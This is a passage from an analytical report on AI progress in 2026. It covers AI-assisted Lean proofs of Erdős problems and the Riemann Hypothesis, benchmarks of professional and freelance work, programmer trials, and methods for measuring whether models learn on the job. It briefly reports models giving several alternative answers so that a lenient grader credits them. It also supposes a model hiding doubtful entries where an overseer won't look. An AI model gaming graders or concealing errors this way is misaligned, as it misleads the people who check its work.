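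Having to write the proof in Lean makes the test harder than the mathematics alone would. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, its written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite. A model may therefore find a correct argument but run out of money before it finishes translating it into Lean.

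By 29 October, people and models had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from a single OpenAI release on 6 October. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its agents about 4,000 problems and claimed solutions to at least 372 (9%). The average solution took computing power equal to about three hours of reasoning with the company's public models. If failed attempts took as long, the total was about 32 hours per solution, which is very little for problems that had stumped experts for decades.

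But OpenAI has not said which problems its model failed on, and only 127 of the solutions came with Lean code. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI has withdrawn three of the 722 manuscripts, all from the group without Lean proofs.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that certain zeros of a function tied to the prime numbers all lie on one line. If so, the number of primes up to any given size stays close to its expected value. Mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that assume he was right. Tao suggested in October 2026 that a proof might come around 2050.

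Anthropic had already had Claude work on the problem in August. Claude did not solve it but produced a new result on a related question. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had helped examine that result, began his own work with Claude on 6 October, the day of OpenAI's release. That release included a weaker form of the hypothesis, which mathematicians call quasi-Riemann. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) dates the breakthrough to 15 November and the proof of a more general version to the next day. On 20 November Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with a four-page statement and no written proof.

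The communities that maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks.

| Check | How the communities made it | Error that it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is right | Mathlib already contained the hypothesis, and experts had vetted the wording | Proving something that only resembles it |
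| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof | Missing or broken files |
| The code proves that statement | Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's | A changed definition or a substituted theorem |
| The proof is valid | Several checkers in different programming languages accepted it | A bug in one checker |

The checkers worked on an exported copy, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. An error is still possible, but it would require matching faults in several separately written programs. The bookkeeper's addition could confirm the wrong invoices because it had nothing like the first and third checks.

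### Who did what

In a statement quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes how he and Claude divided the work. The starting point was a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar result in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's method builds a function of limited complexity that is zero many times over at every point he wants to count. Such a function can have only so many zeros, which limits the number of points. Ensuring these repeated zeros requires calculus, but whole numbers cannot be differentiated.

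Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a toy version of the problem. He chose to combine them and guided Claude to a setting where the same trick might work for whole numbers, with a chain of transformations called theta lifts in place of calculus. Claude then supplied dozens of steps that astonished him. He singles out its suggestion to use √X lifts for a sum over numbers up to X, which means a thousand lifts for a sum up to a million. He writes that near the end Claude "far outpaced me".

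So a person supplied much of the plan, and the model found steps that he could not. This account comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude, though some of it is unflattering to him. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he admits in a footnote that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them might make no sense. The proof is not evidence that Claude could have done it alone. Nobody can calculate a c or a p for it either, because the number of other approaches that people and models tried and dropped is unclear.

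### A proof that nobody had read

Volunteers tried to shrink the code by deleting whatever the final theorem did not use. They could remove only about 8%, and their version never compiled. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two much shorter versions, one of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000.

ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* describes how they shortened the proof. They replaced each definition with its full contents, which turned the proof into one long chain and exposed repetition across thousands of files. They then simplified the chain, found new arguments for some parts, and packed it up again. Claude wrote all the code and documentation under human direction. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the compact version takes an hour or two on an ordinary computer. Such drastic editing was safe because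 Lean could check whether the shortened proof still passed.

Shortening the code does not by itself explain the proof, but Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has set out the core argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. One central idea is to construct objects that must be divisible by a very large number but cannot be large. A whole number below 1,000 that is divisible by 1,000 can only be zero, and the proof uses a far more elaborate version of that conflict.

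Rubinstein's fuller account ran to 265 pages by 22 November and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results, as Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports. Two other accounts run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages, but AI did much of the writing and nobody independent has fully reviewed them. (Several newspapers reported that Alpöge had a written version of more than 250,000 pages. He later said that this was a joke.)

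The largest open question is how much of the proof is new. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said in Hindustan Times's *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof used many things people had toyed with but never put together. His first impression was that the new proof is quite different. It is too early to say whether the new proof contains ideas that will help elsewhere, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a rival draft of more than 900 pages without AI, but he says it is far from ready.

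### Research that no program can grade

People have to check proofs written in prose. First Proof (2026), a project run by mathematicians, gave five AI systems ten research problems that already had solutions of at most 12 pages. Thirty experts met for two days to grade the results. GPT-6 Astra on its own got seven right for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness built around Astra, got nine right for $1,888, so the two extra solutions cost over $900 each. A system built on Kimi K3, an open model, spent about $2,000, and every answer it submitted contained major errors. These problems are easier than Bloom's because they have short, known solutions, but the results show that the best models can do research mathematics without translating it into Lean.

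A formally checked proof can also differ from the paper published with it. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean proof in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, does not correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but someone who reads the paper to learn why would be studying a different argument.

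Most research has no equivalent of Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' original authors graded the work and rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome.

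Part of the split probably exists because a program can detect that an agent's code crashed, but no program can detect that an experiment ran perfectly and answered the wrong question. If the agent had made a thousand attempts, the graders would have had to read a thousand papers to pick out a good one. The lack of an automatic check may not be the whole explanation, though, since a competent researcher also lacks one and still notices when a line of work is unproductive.

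Two papers are a very small sample, and authors who have spent months on a question may grade harshly. The models were also older than Astra. But graders who know a problem that well are better able than most reviewers to tell real progress from a plausible write-up.

### What the solver keeps

It is now hard to argue that models lag behind people on difficult problems that can be stated formally and checked by a computer. Models have solved hundreds of these problems after people had failed at them for decades. But that doesn't mean a model will probably solve the next one, since OpenAI's unreleased model failed on about nine in ten and Astra on nearly all of Bloom's list. Where the answer needs judgement, the little evidence there is still favours people. *Understanding AI* points out that the ability behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

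Solving a problem does not by itself make a model better at the next one. Astra solved problem 74 from scratch six times, at costs from $47 to $271, because each attempt started from the same weights. A mathematician who had found the counterexample once could write it down from memory. She would also have learned which approaches fail, and might recognize a similar problem years later.

The proof remains, and a developer can store it, put it in a context window or include it in the next model's training data. Epoch expects published solutions to reach later models this way and plans to leave those problems out when it compares those models. Other people can also build on the proof. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of functions. Its Lean code compiles but relies on three outside assumptions, and somebody still has to confirm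 that these match known theorems.

To find out whether a model had gained a skill, a researcher could train it on the Riemann proof and then give it related problems without showing it the proof. If it solved them using fewer resources than an otherwise identical model not trained on the proof, it would have learned something more general than the answer. Alpöge could take a similar test, since he has said he still has to master much of the mathematics in his own proof.

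## Performance on paid work

Most paid work has no automatic checker like Lean, so someone who knows the job has to judge the result, or at least write down what a good result must contain. Three tests take this approach with tasks from real occupations. They differ mainly in how much the model is told and in what counts as success. All three score only a first attempt.

### Tasks with everything in the prompt

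*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own past work. Each task has a request, often some files, and a professional's result. The 220 tasks that OpenAI published take an expert an average of about seven hours each.

Other professionals in the same occupation compared the model's work with the expert's without being told which was which. In October 2025 they rated 47.6% of the results from the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as the expert's or better. Graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so some of these judgments reflect personal taste. A second group of experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost and most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the person's. About 29% of their ratings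 were "bad" or "catastrophic".

The prompts used by Patwardhan and colleagues contain all the context a task needs. The researchers left out work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge, a firm's private software or talking to people. They also tested GPT-5 on prompts cut to 42% of their original length, which no longer explained where to find the data or how to approach the problem. It did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what was missing. Real requests from small-firm owners are usually more like the shortened prompts.

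Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated whether a professional would save time by letting a model try first:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w)·H

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, and a professional needed 109 minutes to review its work, which was good enough 39% of the time. Otherwise the professional did the whole task, which took 404 minutes. The expected total is 360 minutes, 11% less than without the model. With the same times, a model whose work was good enough less than 28% of the time would make the task take longer on average. Even a model whose work was always good enough would make the professional only 3.6 times as fast, because reviewing would still take 109 minutes.

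The saving therefore depends heavily on R, which learning on the job would lower. A manager usually checks an employee's work less closely in the sixth month than in the first. She could do the same with a model if it stopped repeating mistakes she had already corrected.

Newer models score much higher, but on a different scale. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write tests and training data for AI developers, reported in *APEX Benchmarks* in November 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 88.3% on 213 of the public tasks. Mercor does not explain there how it graded the work, so the score doesn't mean that the model matched experts 88% of the time. On 132 new tasks that Mercor wrote in the same style, Opus 5.5 scored 75.8%, and the four other leading models listed scored 9.5 to 17.9 points lower than on the public tasks. The new tasks may be harder, or developers may have trained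 their models on something close to the public ones. Mercor sells new tasks, so it benefits if people believe the second explanation.

### Projects that a client paid for

The second test, from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), uses 240 finished projects, most of them bought from freelancers, including 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements, sound editing and small web games. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost the client $200. The model gets the client's brief and files, and three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

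In October 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects (six). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% (38 projects) by July 2026. Import AI (2026) had given 16.1% earlier that month, a difference of less than one project. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%.

Some of this rise comes from a better setup. The newer models had up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second copy of the model that criticized drafts the way a demanding client would. Even so, the Center for AI Safety published three examples of Fable 5's work and says a client would have rejected all three. One project was to redesign an engagement ring around a stone of a different shape. Fable's ring looked much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs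 holding the stone were crudely rounded.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human judges with an AI model. It tuned this automated judge until it agreed with the human judges on older systems' work, then applied it to newer systems. The automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human judges did. Judging a 3D model properly requires opening it in the right program and looking at it from several sides, which is also difficult for the AI systems doing the projects.

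### House rules in somebody else's email

The third test comes closest to ordinary office work. For *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) had teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers act out 33 client projects for five to ten days each. The teams left behind emails, spreadsheets and presentations, with an average of 166 files per project. Experts then wrote 480 tasks that an AI model must complete using those files, without asking questions. One task is to calculate a company's price–earnings ratio, using the share price from a valuation model and the earnings from a particular set of accounts.

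Experts also wrote a list of requirements for each task, about four on average, and another model checks whether the work meets all of them. Its verdicts matched human graders' 98.5% of the time. Experts did 96 of the tasks from scratch without having seen them before, taking an average of 1.37 hours per task. Vidgen and colleagues used this to check the tasks and the time estimates, but did not publish a human pass rate to compare with the models'.

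In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of the tasks. Each model tried every task eight times, starting from scratch each time. GPT-5.2 passed 40.0% of the tasks at least once but only 11.0% all eight times, so a firm using it would have had trouble predicting which work to check.

*Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a September revision of the benchmark. Some models had given several alternative answers to questions with one right answer, and the old grader gave them credit if any of the answers was correct. The new grader gives no credit for such responses. The revision also has 240 tasks instead of 480, and it leaves the firm's conventions, such as whether to use a mean or a median, in old emails and documents for the model to find.

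Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched the messages in only about 15% of their attempts, although their instructions said that useful information might be there. When Kimi K3 did search, its results improved more than any other model's. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched 93.1% of the time, but Claude models were generally better at using what they found. Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 68.6%, while GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent, passing 56.3% of the tasks in all four attempts.

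If a new bookkeeper never opened the old correspondence, someone would soon tell them to. The model's owner could tell the model the same thing, but Bennett and colleagues had in effect already done so.

Gemini 4 Carbon leads Mercor's November table with 84.2%. Mercor does not label the measure in the table, though it ranked the September results by tasks passed in full. The tasks, grader and tools have changed since the 24.0% result, so the rise overstates or understates the models' progress by an unknown amount. *Is Bash All You Need?* warns that even runs from the same year are not directly comparable if they use different reasoning settings and versions of the tools.

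| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model gets | A detailed request, often with files | A client's brief and files | A short request and a project's files and emails |
| Typical human time | 7 hours (mean) | 11.5 hours (median) | 1 to 2 hours |
| Standard | An expert's result | The freelancer's result | A list of requirements |
| Who grades | Experts, without names | Trained evaluators | A model |
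| Best first result | 47.6%, October 2025 | 2.5%, October 2025 | 24.0%, January 2026 |
| Later result | 88.3%, November 2026, Mercor's grading | 15.8%, July 2026 | 84.2%, November 2026, revised test |

### Why the scores are so far apart

In the autumn of 2025, models came close to matching experts on GDPval but failed nearly every freelance project in a study by Mazeika and colleagues. Missing context explains less of this difference than one might expect. The freelancers supplied the briefs, and the study included only projects that could be completed from the files provided, without talking to the client. A freelancer working for a new client also lacks months of experience with that client, so slow learning on the job can't be the main reason for the low scores.

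The kind of work matters more. GDPval includes some video and design files, but much of it is documents, spreadsheets and slides. Success in freelance projects often depends on whether the result looks or sounds right. The models that Mazeika and colleagues tested did well at separating vocals from a backing track, making logos, writing reports and coding interactive charts. They did badly at architecture and game development, where they could not detect their own mistakes. One model delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. In another project, a house looked different from one view to the next.

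Models have more chances to make such mistakes on long projects, and on GDPval the 2025 models did worse as tasks got longer. But the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the freelance projects. Models failed at some jobs that a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a fast-moving game, and finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours.

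The standard of success also differs. An expert may prefer a report with one formatting fault to a dull one with none. But a client who ordered a video and its source files can't use a delivery with corrupt source files. In roughly 400 evaluations of the 2025 systems, graders found corrupted files in 17.6% of deliveries and missing parts in 35.7%.

Scores vary this much even within one profession. Gemini 4 Argon scores 82.4% on APEX-Agents, where a third of the original tasks were legal, but only 27.4% on a test by Mercor and the legal AI company Harvey. That test covers 24 areas of law and grades finished memos and marked-up contracts, whereas 422 of the 480 original APEX-Agents tasks needed only a written reply. An employer who saw only one of these scores would badly misjudge how good the model was at legal work.

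In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed all three tests for Epoch AI. They expect models with higher scores to be more useful, but note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that a model could take over a profession. Vidgen and colleagues' survey of 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers suggests what the tests leave out. Respondents spent 47% of their time on the core work of their profession, 28% on meetings and other communication, and 9% on learning.

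### Programmers who know the project

These tests leave out the years of familiarity that experienced programmers have with one body of work. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 programmers on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and METR chose at random whether they could use AI tools on each one.

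The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI slowed them most on the tasks they knew best. A programmer who already knows which line to change may spend longer explaining the bug to a model and checking its answer than she would spend fixing it herself. The models also lacked information about the project's unwritten conventions. The slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%, and the estimate is for tools that people no longer use.

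METR published results from a second trial in February 2026. Programmers from the original group now took 18% less time with AI (with a range from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), so AI may have had no effect in either group. METR thought the real saving was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided.

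Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time on four of them and makes no difference to the other six. The true saving is 20%, but if the programmer withholds three of the four tasks where AI helps, the trial will find a saving of only 7%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part, and it was hard to time people who had several agents running at once. METR decided to redesign the experiment. Better tools are surely one reason the estimate changed, but the trial can't show how much of the change they caused.

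The results suggest that familiarity with a project helped programmers more than an early-2025 model did, and that a better model could be useful even to programmers who knew the project well. They don't show that the model had become familiar with the project, because the programmers still chose the tasks, explained them and rejected bad answers. To measure the effect of familiarity, a researcher would have to give the same tasks to a model, a good programmer new to the project and one of the project's veterans.

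Mercor's programming scores give a rough hint of how much unfamiliarity with a project's conventions hurts a model's performance. Claude Opus 5 scored 93.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of public bugs where a fix only has to pass the project's automated tests, and 82.0% on new problems of the same kind. It scored 53.4% on FrontierCode, which project maintainers helped build and which also requires changes to stay within scope and follow the project's conventions. The tasks differ in difficulty and Opus 5 had less time to think on FrontierCode, so unfamiliarity with those conventions can explain only part of the drop from 82.0% to 53.4%.

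### Inside the laboratories

An AI laboratory is an unusually good place for a model to work because its employees know how to use models, its records are mostly digital, and it can train the next model on whatever the last one got wrong. A model that can't learn a job there will probably have trouble learning it in a small firm.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported by Help Net Security, a person had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. A manager might expect the same of a human intern, but would also expect to intervene less often by the end of the summer. The figure doesn't show whether the system needed less intervention over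 time.

Anthropic reported in the same month that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge who had led it. The rise reflects several new and better models introduced during those six months, as well as better harnesses and staff who had learned what to delegate. It therefore does not isolate what any one model learned from its work at Anthropic.

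Linford (2026), in *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold*, reports newer figures from the company's amended prospectus. Claude now writes over 90% of Anthropic's new code, and in April the company's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, exceeded its payroll. Anthropic also warned investors that AI might soon speed up the company's research enough to cross a threshold in its safety policy.

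All these figures come from companies describing their own products, and in Anthropic's case from a company about to sell shares. They also measure different things. Code is easy to count, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more work gets done. Linford reports that agents at Meta wrote 220% more code while the company shipped only 36% more features, or about 2.4 times as much code per feature. Meta had planned to cut some teams by up to 60% but shelved the plan.

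### What would another five months fix?

A person who does a job badly in the first week may lack information or skill, or may not have noticed their mistakes. Models' recorded failures fall into similar groups, but time on the job helps with some groups more than others.

| Cause | Example | What would help a model |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | GPT-5 did worse when prompts left out where to find the data | Access to records, and a habit of searching them or asking |
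| Missing skill | Drawings made of simple shapes, like a child's | More training, or a better model |
| Poor perception | A house that changes between views | Better vision, and checking the work in the right program |
| No improvement with repetition | Black squares in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs | A stored instruction, or training on corrections |

The black squares are the clearest case of a model repeating a mistake. They appeared because GPT-5 used characters that some programs can't display, and it kept using them because it retained nothing from one task to the next. Patwardhan and colleagues then wrote a prompt that told it to avoid such characters and look at its pages before submitting them. This eliminated the squares, but the share of its presentations with serious formatting errors fell only from 86% to 64%.

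A page of instructions can fix a model's habit if somebody notices the habit and writes the page, but it won't enable a model to detect that a voice-over sounds robotic. Poor quality was the most common complaint about the freelance projects, affecting 45.6% of the 2025 deliveries, and a note to "make it look professional" is little use if the model can't tell whether the work looks professional. A designer with the same weakness would probably improve over five months of criticism, but a model with fixed weights wouldn't improve until its developer updated it.

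Missing context is the failure that most resembles the bookkeeper's first month. Some models already search the files reliably, but others don't read the file that contains the answer. This is odd, because a model could read all 166 files in the time a person takes to open one. The failure may be easy to fix with training now that Bennett and colleagues have measured it.

None of the three tests could have detected improvement with repetition, whether or not the models were capable of it. In APEX-Agents, the model starts each of the eight attempts with no memory of the others, so their average doesn't show how it would perform after months on the job. The leading score on freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 15.8% because a better model, also new to the work, replaced the previous leader.

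The same goes for an accounting test from Mercor and Ramp, a company that makes finance software. Gemini 4 Argon scores 71.5% on its 100 professional tasks, which involve accounting programs, spreadsheets and PDFs. That happens to be close to the 71 that the invented model got right in its first month, but nobody has published a second-month result for the real model.

### Changing the job to suit the model

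One objection is that all this evidence comes from testing models in jobs designed for people. Firms grouped tasks into roles that one person could learn and fit into a working day, because for most of history only people were available. A model may do badly in such a role because of how the role is designed. People have organized work around each other for thousands of years, but have had little time to learn how to organize it around models.

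The owner and the supplier could remove the bookkeeper's hardest problems by changing how they pay and invoice. She has to remember that the owner pays for fuel for two vehicles with one card, but the owner could get a second card. The supplier could put a unique number on every invoice so that software would reject duplicates. A firm that made enough of these changes would have little left for anyone to learn in six months, and a developer could supply all such firms with copies of one trained model.

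Some firms have begun to reorganize. Linford cites Anthropic records in which junior employees fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires, while the share of work sessions spent supervising agents rose to 22%. These changes are consistent with a company reshaping its jobs around models, but Anthropic makes models, so it is hardly typical.

Some goals stay the same however a firm divides up the work. A power station has to deliver electricity, and the people building it will run into problems with the ground, the suppliers and the local council that have no standard procedure. No group of language models could yet build a power station on its own, as people have. Better tools would prevent some of the models' failures, but for now people have to notice those failures and design the tools.

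Each firm also has to pay for its own redesign, as it does for local teaching, and the redesign goes out of date when, for example, the owner buys a motorbike or a new supplier refuses to number its invoices. A large company can spread the cost of standardizing over thousands of similar transactions. A firm with 100 awkward payments a month may find it cheaper to employ someone who learns, particularly if much of the awkwardness comes from customers and suppliers it can't reorganize.

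The objection is strongest for routine work in large organisations, where standardizing was already worthwhile before language models. It is weaker for the remaining jobs, which firms still give to people partly because the work keeps changing. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches directly. One way would be for one firm to redesign its bookkeeping around a model while a similar firm trains a new bookkeeper, and to compare errors and costs after a year.

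## How to tell whether the gap is closing

Suppose a researcher finds forty small firms that each need a new bookkeeper, and randomly assigns a person to twenty of them and a model to the other twenty. All the bookkeepers start on the same day with the same kinds of old ledgers and supplier lists, and every owner agrees to answer questions and correct the mistakes she notices. Each month an outside accountant, who doesn't know which firms have a model, checks 100 payments from each firm, choosing ones that need judgement specific to that firm. The researcher records the errors, the cost of the work and the hours the owner spent helping. Halfway through the year every firm changes banks, so that some of what the bookkeeper has learned is no longer true.

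The test needs about twenty firms of each kind. In a single firm, luck alone could easily move a score of 75 out of 100 by 4 points, and the difference between two such scores by 6. The bookkeeper in the first invented table gained only 4 points a month on the model, so comparing one firm of each kind would show very little. With twenty of each, luck could easily move the difference between the average scores by only about 1.4 points, or somewhat more in practice, because bookkeepers differ from one another.

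Monthly scores would still mix learning with everything else that changes, such as a run of difficult payments in December. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with this by giving the same system the same tasks twice, once with its accumulated experience and once without. They then calculate

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (best possible score − score without)

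In month six of the first invented table, the model got 76 of 100 payments right with its notes and would have got 71 without them. Its gain is 5/29, or 17% of the room it had for improvement. Nobody can test a bookkeeper without their memory, but an equally qualified newcomer could book the same payments as a baseline. If the newcomer got 55 right and the bookkeeper 80, the bookkeeper's gain would be 25/45, or 56%. The measure also separates learning from new releases. A successor model that scores 85 both with and without the notes has a gain of zero, even though it gets more payments right than the old model.

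### An invented year

The verdict can depend on the month in which the researcher looks. In this invented example, m is the month and the errors are out of 100 payments:

bookkeeper's errors = 5 + 40 × 0.7^(m−1)

model's errors = 15 + 14 × 0.5^(m−1)

The two start with the same scores as before, but now their improvement slows over time. The model improves quickly while it collects notes, then levels off at about 15 errors. The bookkeeper takes longer and levels off at about 5. She needs 20 hours of the owner's help in the first month. This falls toward 2 hours, with the amount above 2 shrinking by 40% a month. The model needs 10 hours in the first month, and the amount above 6 halves each month. Its hours never fall below 6 because the owner never stops checking its work. The bookkeeper's time on these payments costs $900 a month, and the model costs $150. An hour of the owner's time costs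 $60, as does correcting an error.

| Month | Errors, bookkeeper | Errors, model | Hours of help, bookkeeper | Hours of help, model | Total cost, bookkeeper | Total cost, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 29 | 20 | 10 | $4,800 | $2,490 |
| 4 | 19 | 17 | 5.9 | 6.5 | $2,377 | $1,545 |
| 5 | 15 | 16 | 4.3 | 6.3 | $2,036 | $1,478 |
| 10 | 7 | 15 | 2.2 | 6.0 | $1,428 | $1,412 |
| 11 | 6 | 15 | 2.1 | 6.0 | $1,394 | $1,411 |

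In the first month the model is better on every measure. The bookkeeper needs less help than the model from month four, makes fewer mistakes from month five and costs less per month from month eleven. But by then the firm that hired her has spent about $7,400 more in total. Her monthly cost settles at only $90 below the model's, so she would not make up the difference until almost the end of the eighth year. If an error cost $100 instead of $60, she would cost less per month from month eight.

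So a researcher who reports a single winner has chosen one month and one measure, perhaps without noticing. Reporting the full curves and the date of each crossing is more useful.

### Ways to get the wrong answer

A model may appear to learn something on the job that it already knew from training. To guard against this, Li and colleagues invented rules for their games, and Asawa and colleagues disguised ordinary work. In one of the Asawa tasks, a model answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews in which the column names are obscure and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. A system that remembers this needs fewer searches for later questions. Halfway through, the researchers rename the tables and change the format of some of the data. Real firms have plenty of such quirks, but researchers should choose firms whose books have never been public.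 They should also match the people for prior experience, since someone who has worked for three similar firms already knows a good deal.

A fault in the software around the model can look like a failure to learn. In *SWE-Bench-CL*, Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal (2025) arranged 273 bugs from eight software projects into sequences, mostly by date and then by difficulty. They ran models with and without a memory of earlier bugs, using a harness made for a different version of the tasks. Pass rates stayed below about 8.5%, and memory made no difference or slightly lowered them. Joshi and colleagues concluded that the harness was at fault and proposed a new one. The memory had presumably filled up with failed attempts, which would have made it useless even to a good learner.

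A better harness, by contrast, can make a model appear to have learned more than it has. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns against confusing memory with a larger context window or extra computation. If the bookkeeping model improves after getting a new harness in month four, the copy without notes needs the same harness, context window and computing budget to show whether the notes caused the improvement.

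The researcher also has to choose the people before seeing any scores and keep everyone in the results. Even then, the average can change because people leave. If five bookkeepers score 60 and five score 80, their average is 70. If three of the weaker ones resign, the average rises to about 74, although nobody has learned anything. The researcher should report the departures and count the cost of replacing those who left, since an employer would have to pay it.

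Scores based on the owner's corrections would reward a model for mistakes she doesn't notice. The model might post doubtful payments to an account she never opens, or stop asking questions because each one counts as help. People can do this too. The outside accountant's sample protects against this only if neither the person nor the model can tell which payments the accountant will check.

Spending also matters. With GPT-5.4, Asawa and colleagues got a gain of 20.1% for $18.40 just by keeping the whole history in the context window. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, produced a gain of 8.6% with the same model for $62.80. A firm that ran its model ten times on each month's books and kept the best version would have to count all ten runs and the time someone spent choosing between them.

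The gain measure also has a weakness, because a system can score well on it by doing very badly without its memory. A fair report therefore needs to give both the gain and the normalized score, which is measured from a GPT-5.4 baseline without memory. On the database task, much of the leading system's gain arose because its score without memory often fell to zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had a respectable gain of 18.2%, but its normalized score was only 3.5%.

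### What models learn over a sequence of tasks

*Continual Learning Bench* covers six kinds of work, including forecasting sales, playing poker and tracking which radio channels are in use. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, gained 25.4% on average. Models learned most on the radio and sales tasks. They learned almost nothing from a series of epidemiological studies, apparently because misleading correlations confused them. Asawa and colleagues also found that systems often kept early wrong beliefs after feedback had contradicted them. A bookkeeping model with this fault would keep using the old bank's rules after the switch.

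Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStream*, found much smaller effects. They took 50 tasks from each of six existing tests, ranging from phone apps to expert-level academic questions, and tried five ways of saving lessons. The models never saw the correct answers and judged their own attempts. The researchers compared three arrangements: a separate memory for each test, one memory carried through the tests in turn, and all 300 tasks shuffled together.

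| Model | Average score without lessons | Change, separate memories | Change, one test after another | Change, all tests mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45.8% | −0.35 | −0.78 | −0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.6% | +2.71 | +1.98 | +2.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.9% | +1.75 | +1.05 | +0.90 |

The changes are in percentage points. Yan and colleagues suggest that a weak model fails too often to collect useful lessons, but three models are too few to show this. The results are also noisy. One method's score with GPT-5.4 on a customer-service test varied by about 36 points either way, depending on the order of the tasks.

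How a system stores its lessons seems to matter when the work is varied. ACE, which puts its lessons straight into the prompt, gained 2.3 points on average with separate memories but lost 1.3 when the tests were mixed. Methods that look up only the relevant lessons did best in the mixed arrangement, which resembles an office that gives one model invoices, payroll and letters on the same morning.

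The gains may be small partly because doing one task helps little with the next. Asawa and colleagues argue that stringing together tasks from existing tests cannot produce a proper test of learning, because the designers of those tests meant the tasks to be independent. *SWE-Bench-CL* supports this argument. Its bugs come from real projects, yet the correct fixes had an average similarity of only 0.18 on a scale where identical fixes score 1. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) tries a compromise, reusing only existing tasks that share a setting, such as 22 bugs in a single project or 44 faulty queries to a single database.

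### Whether the lessons last

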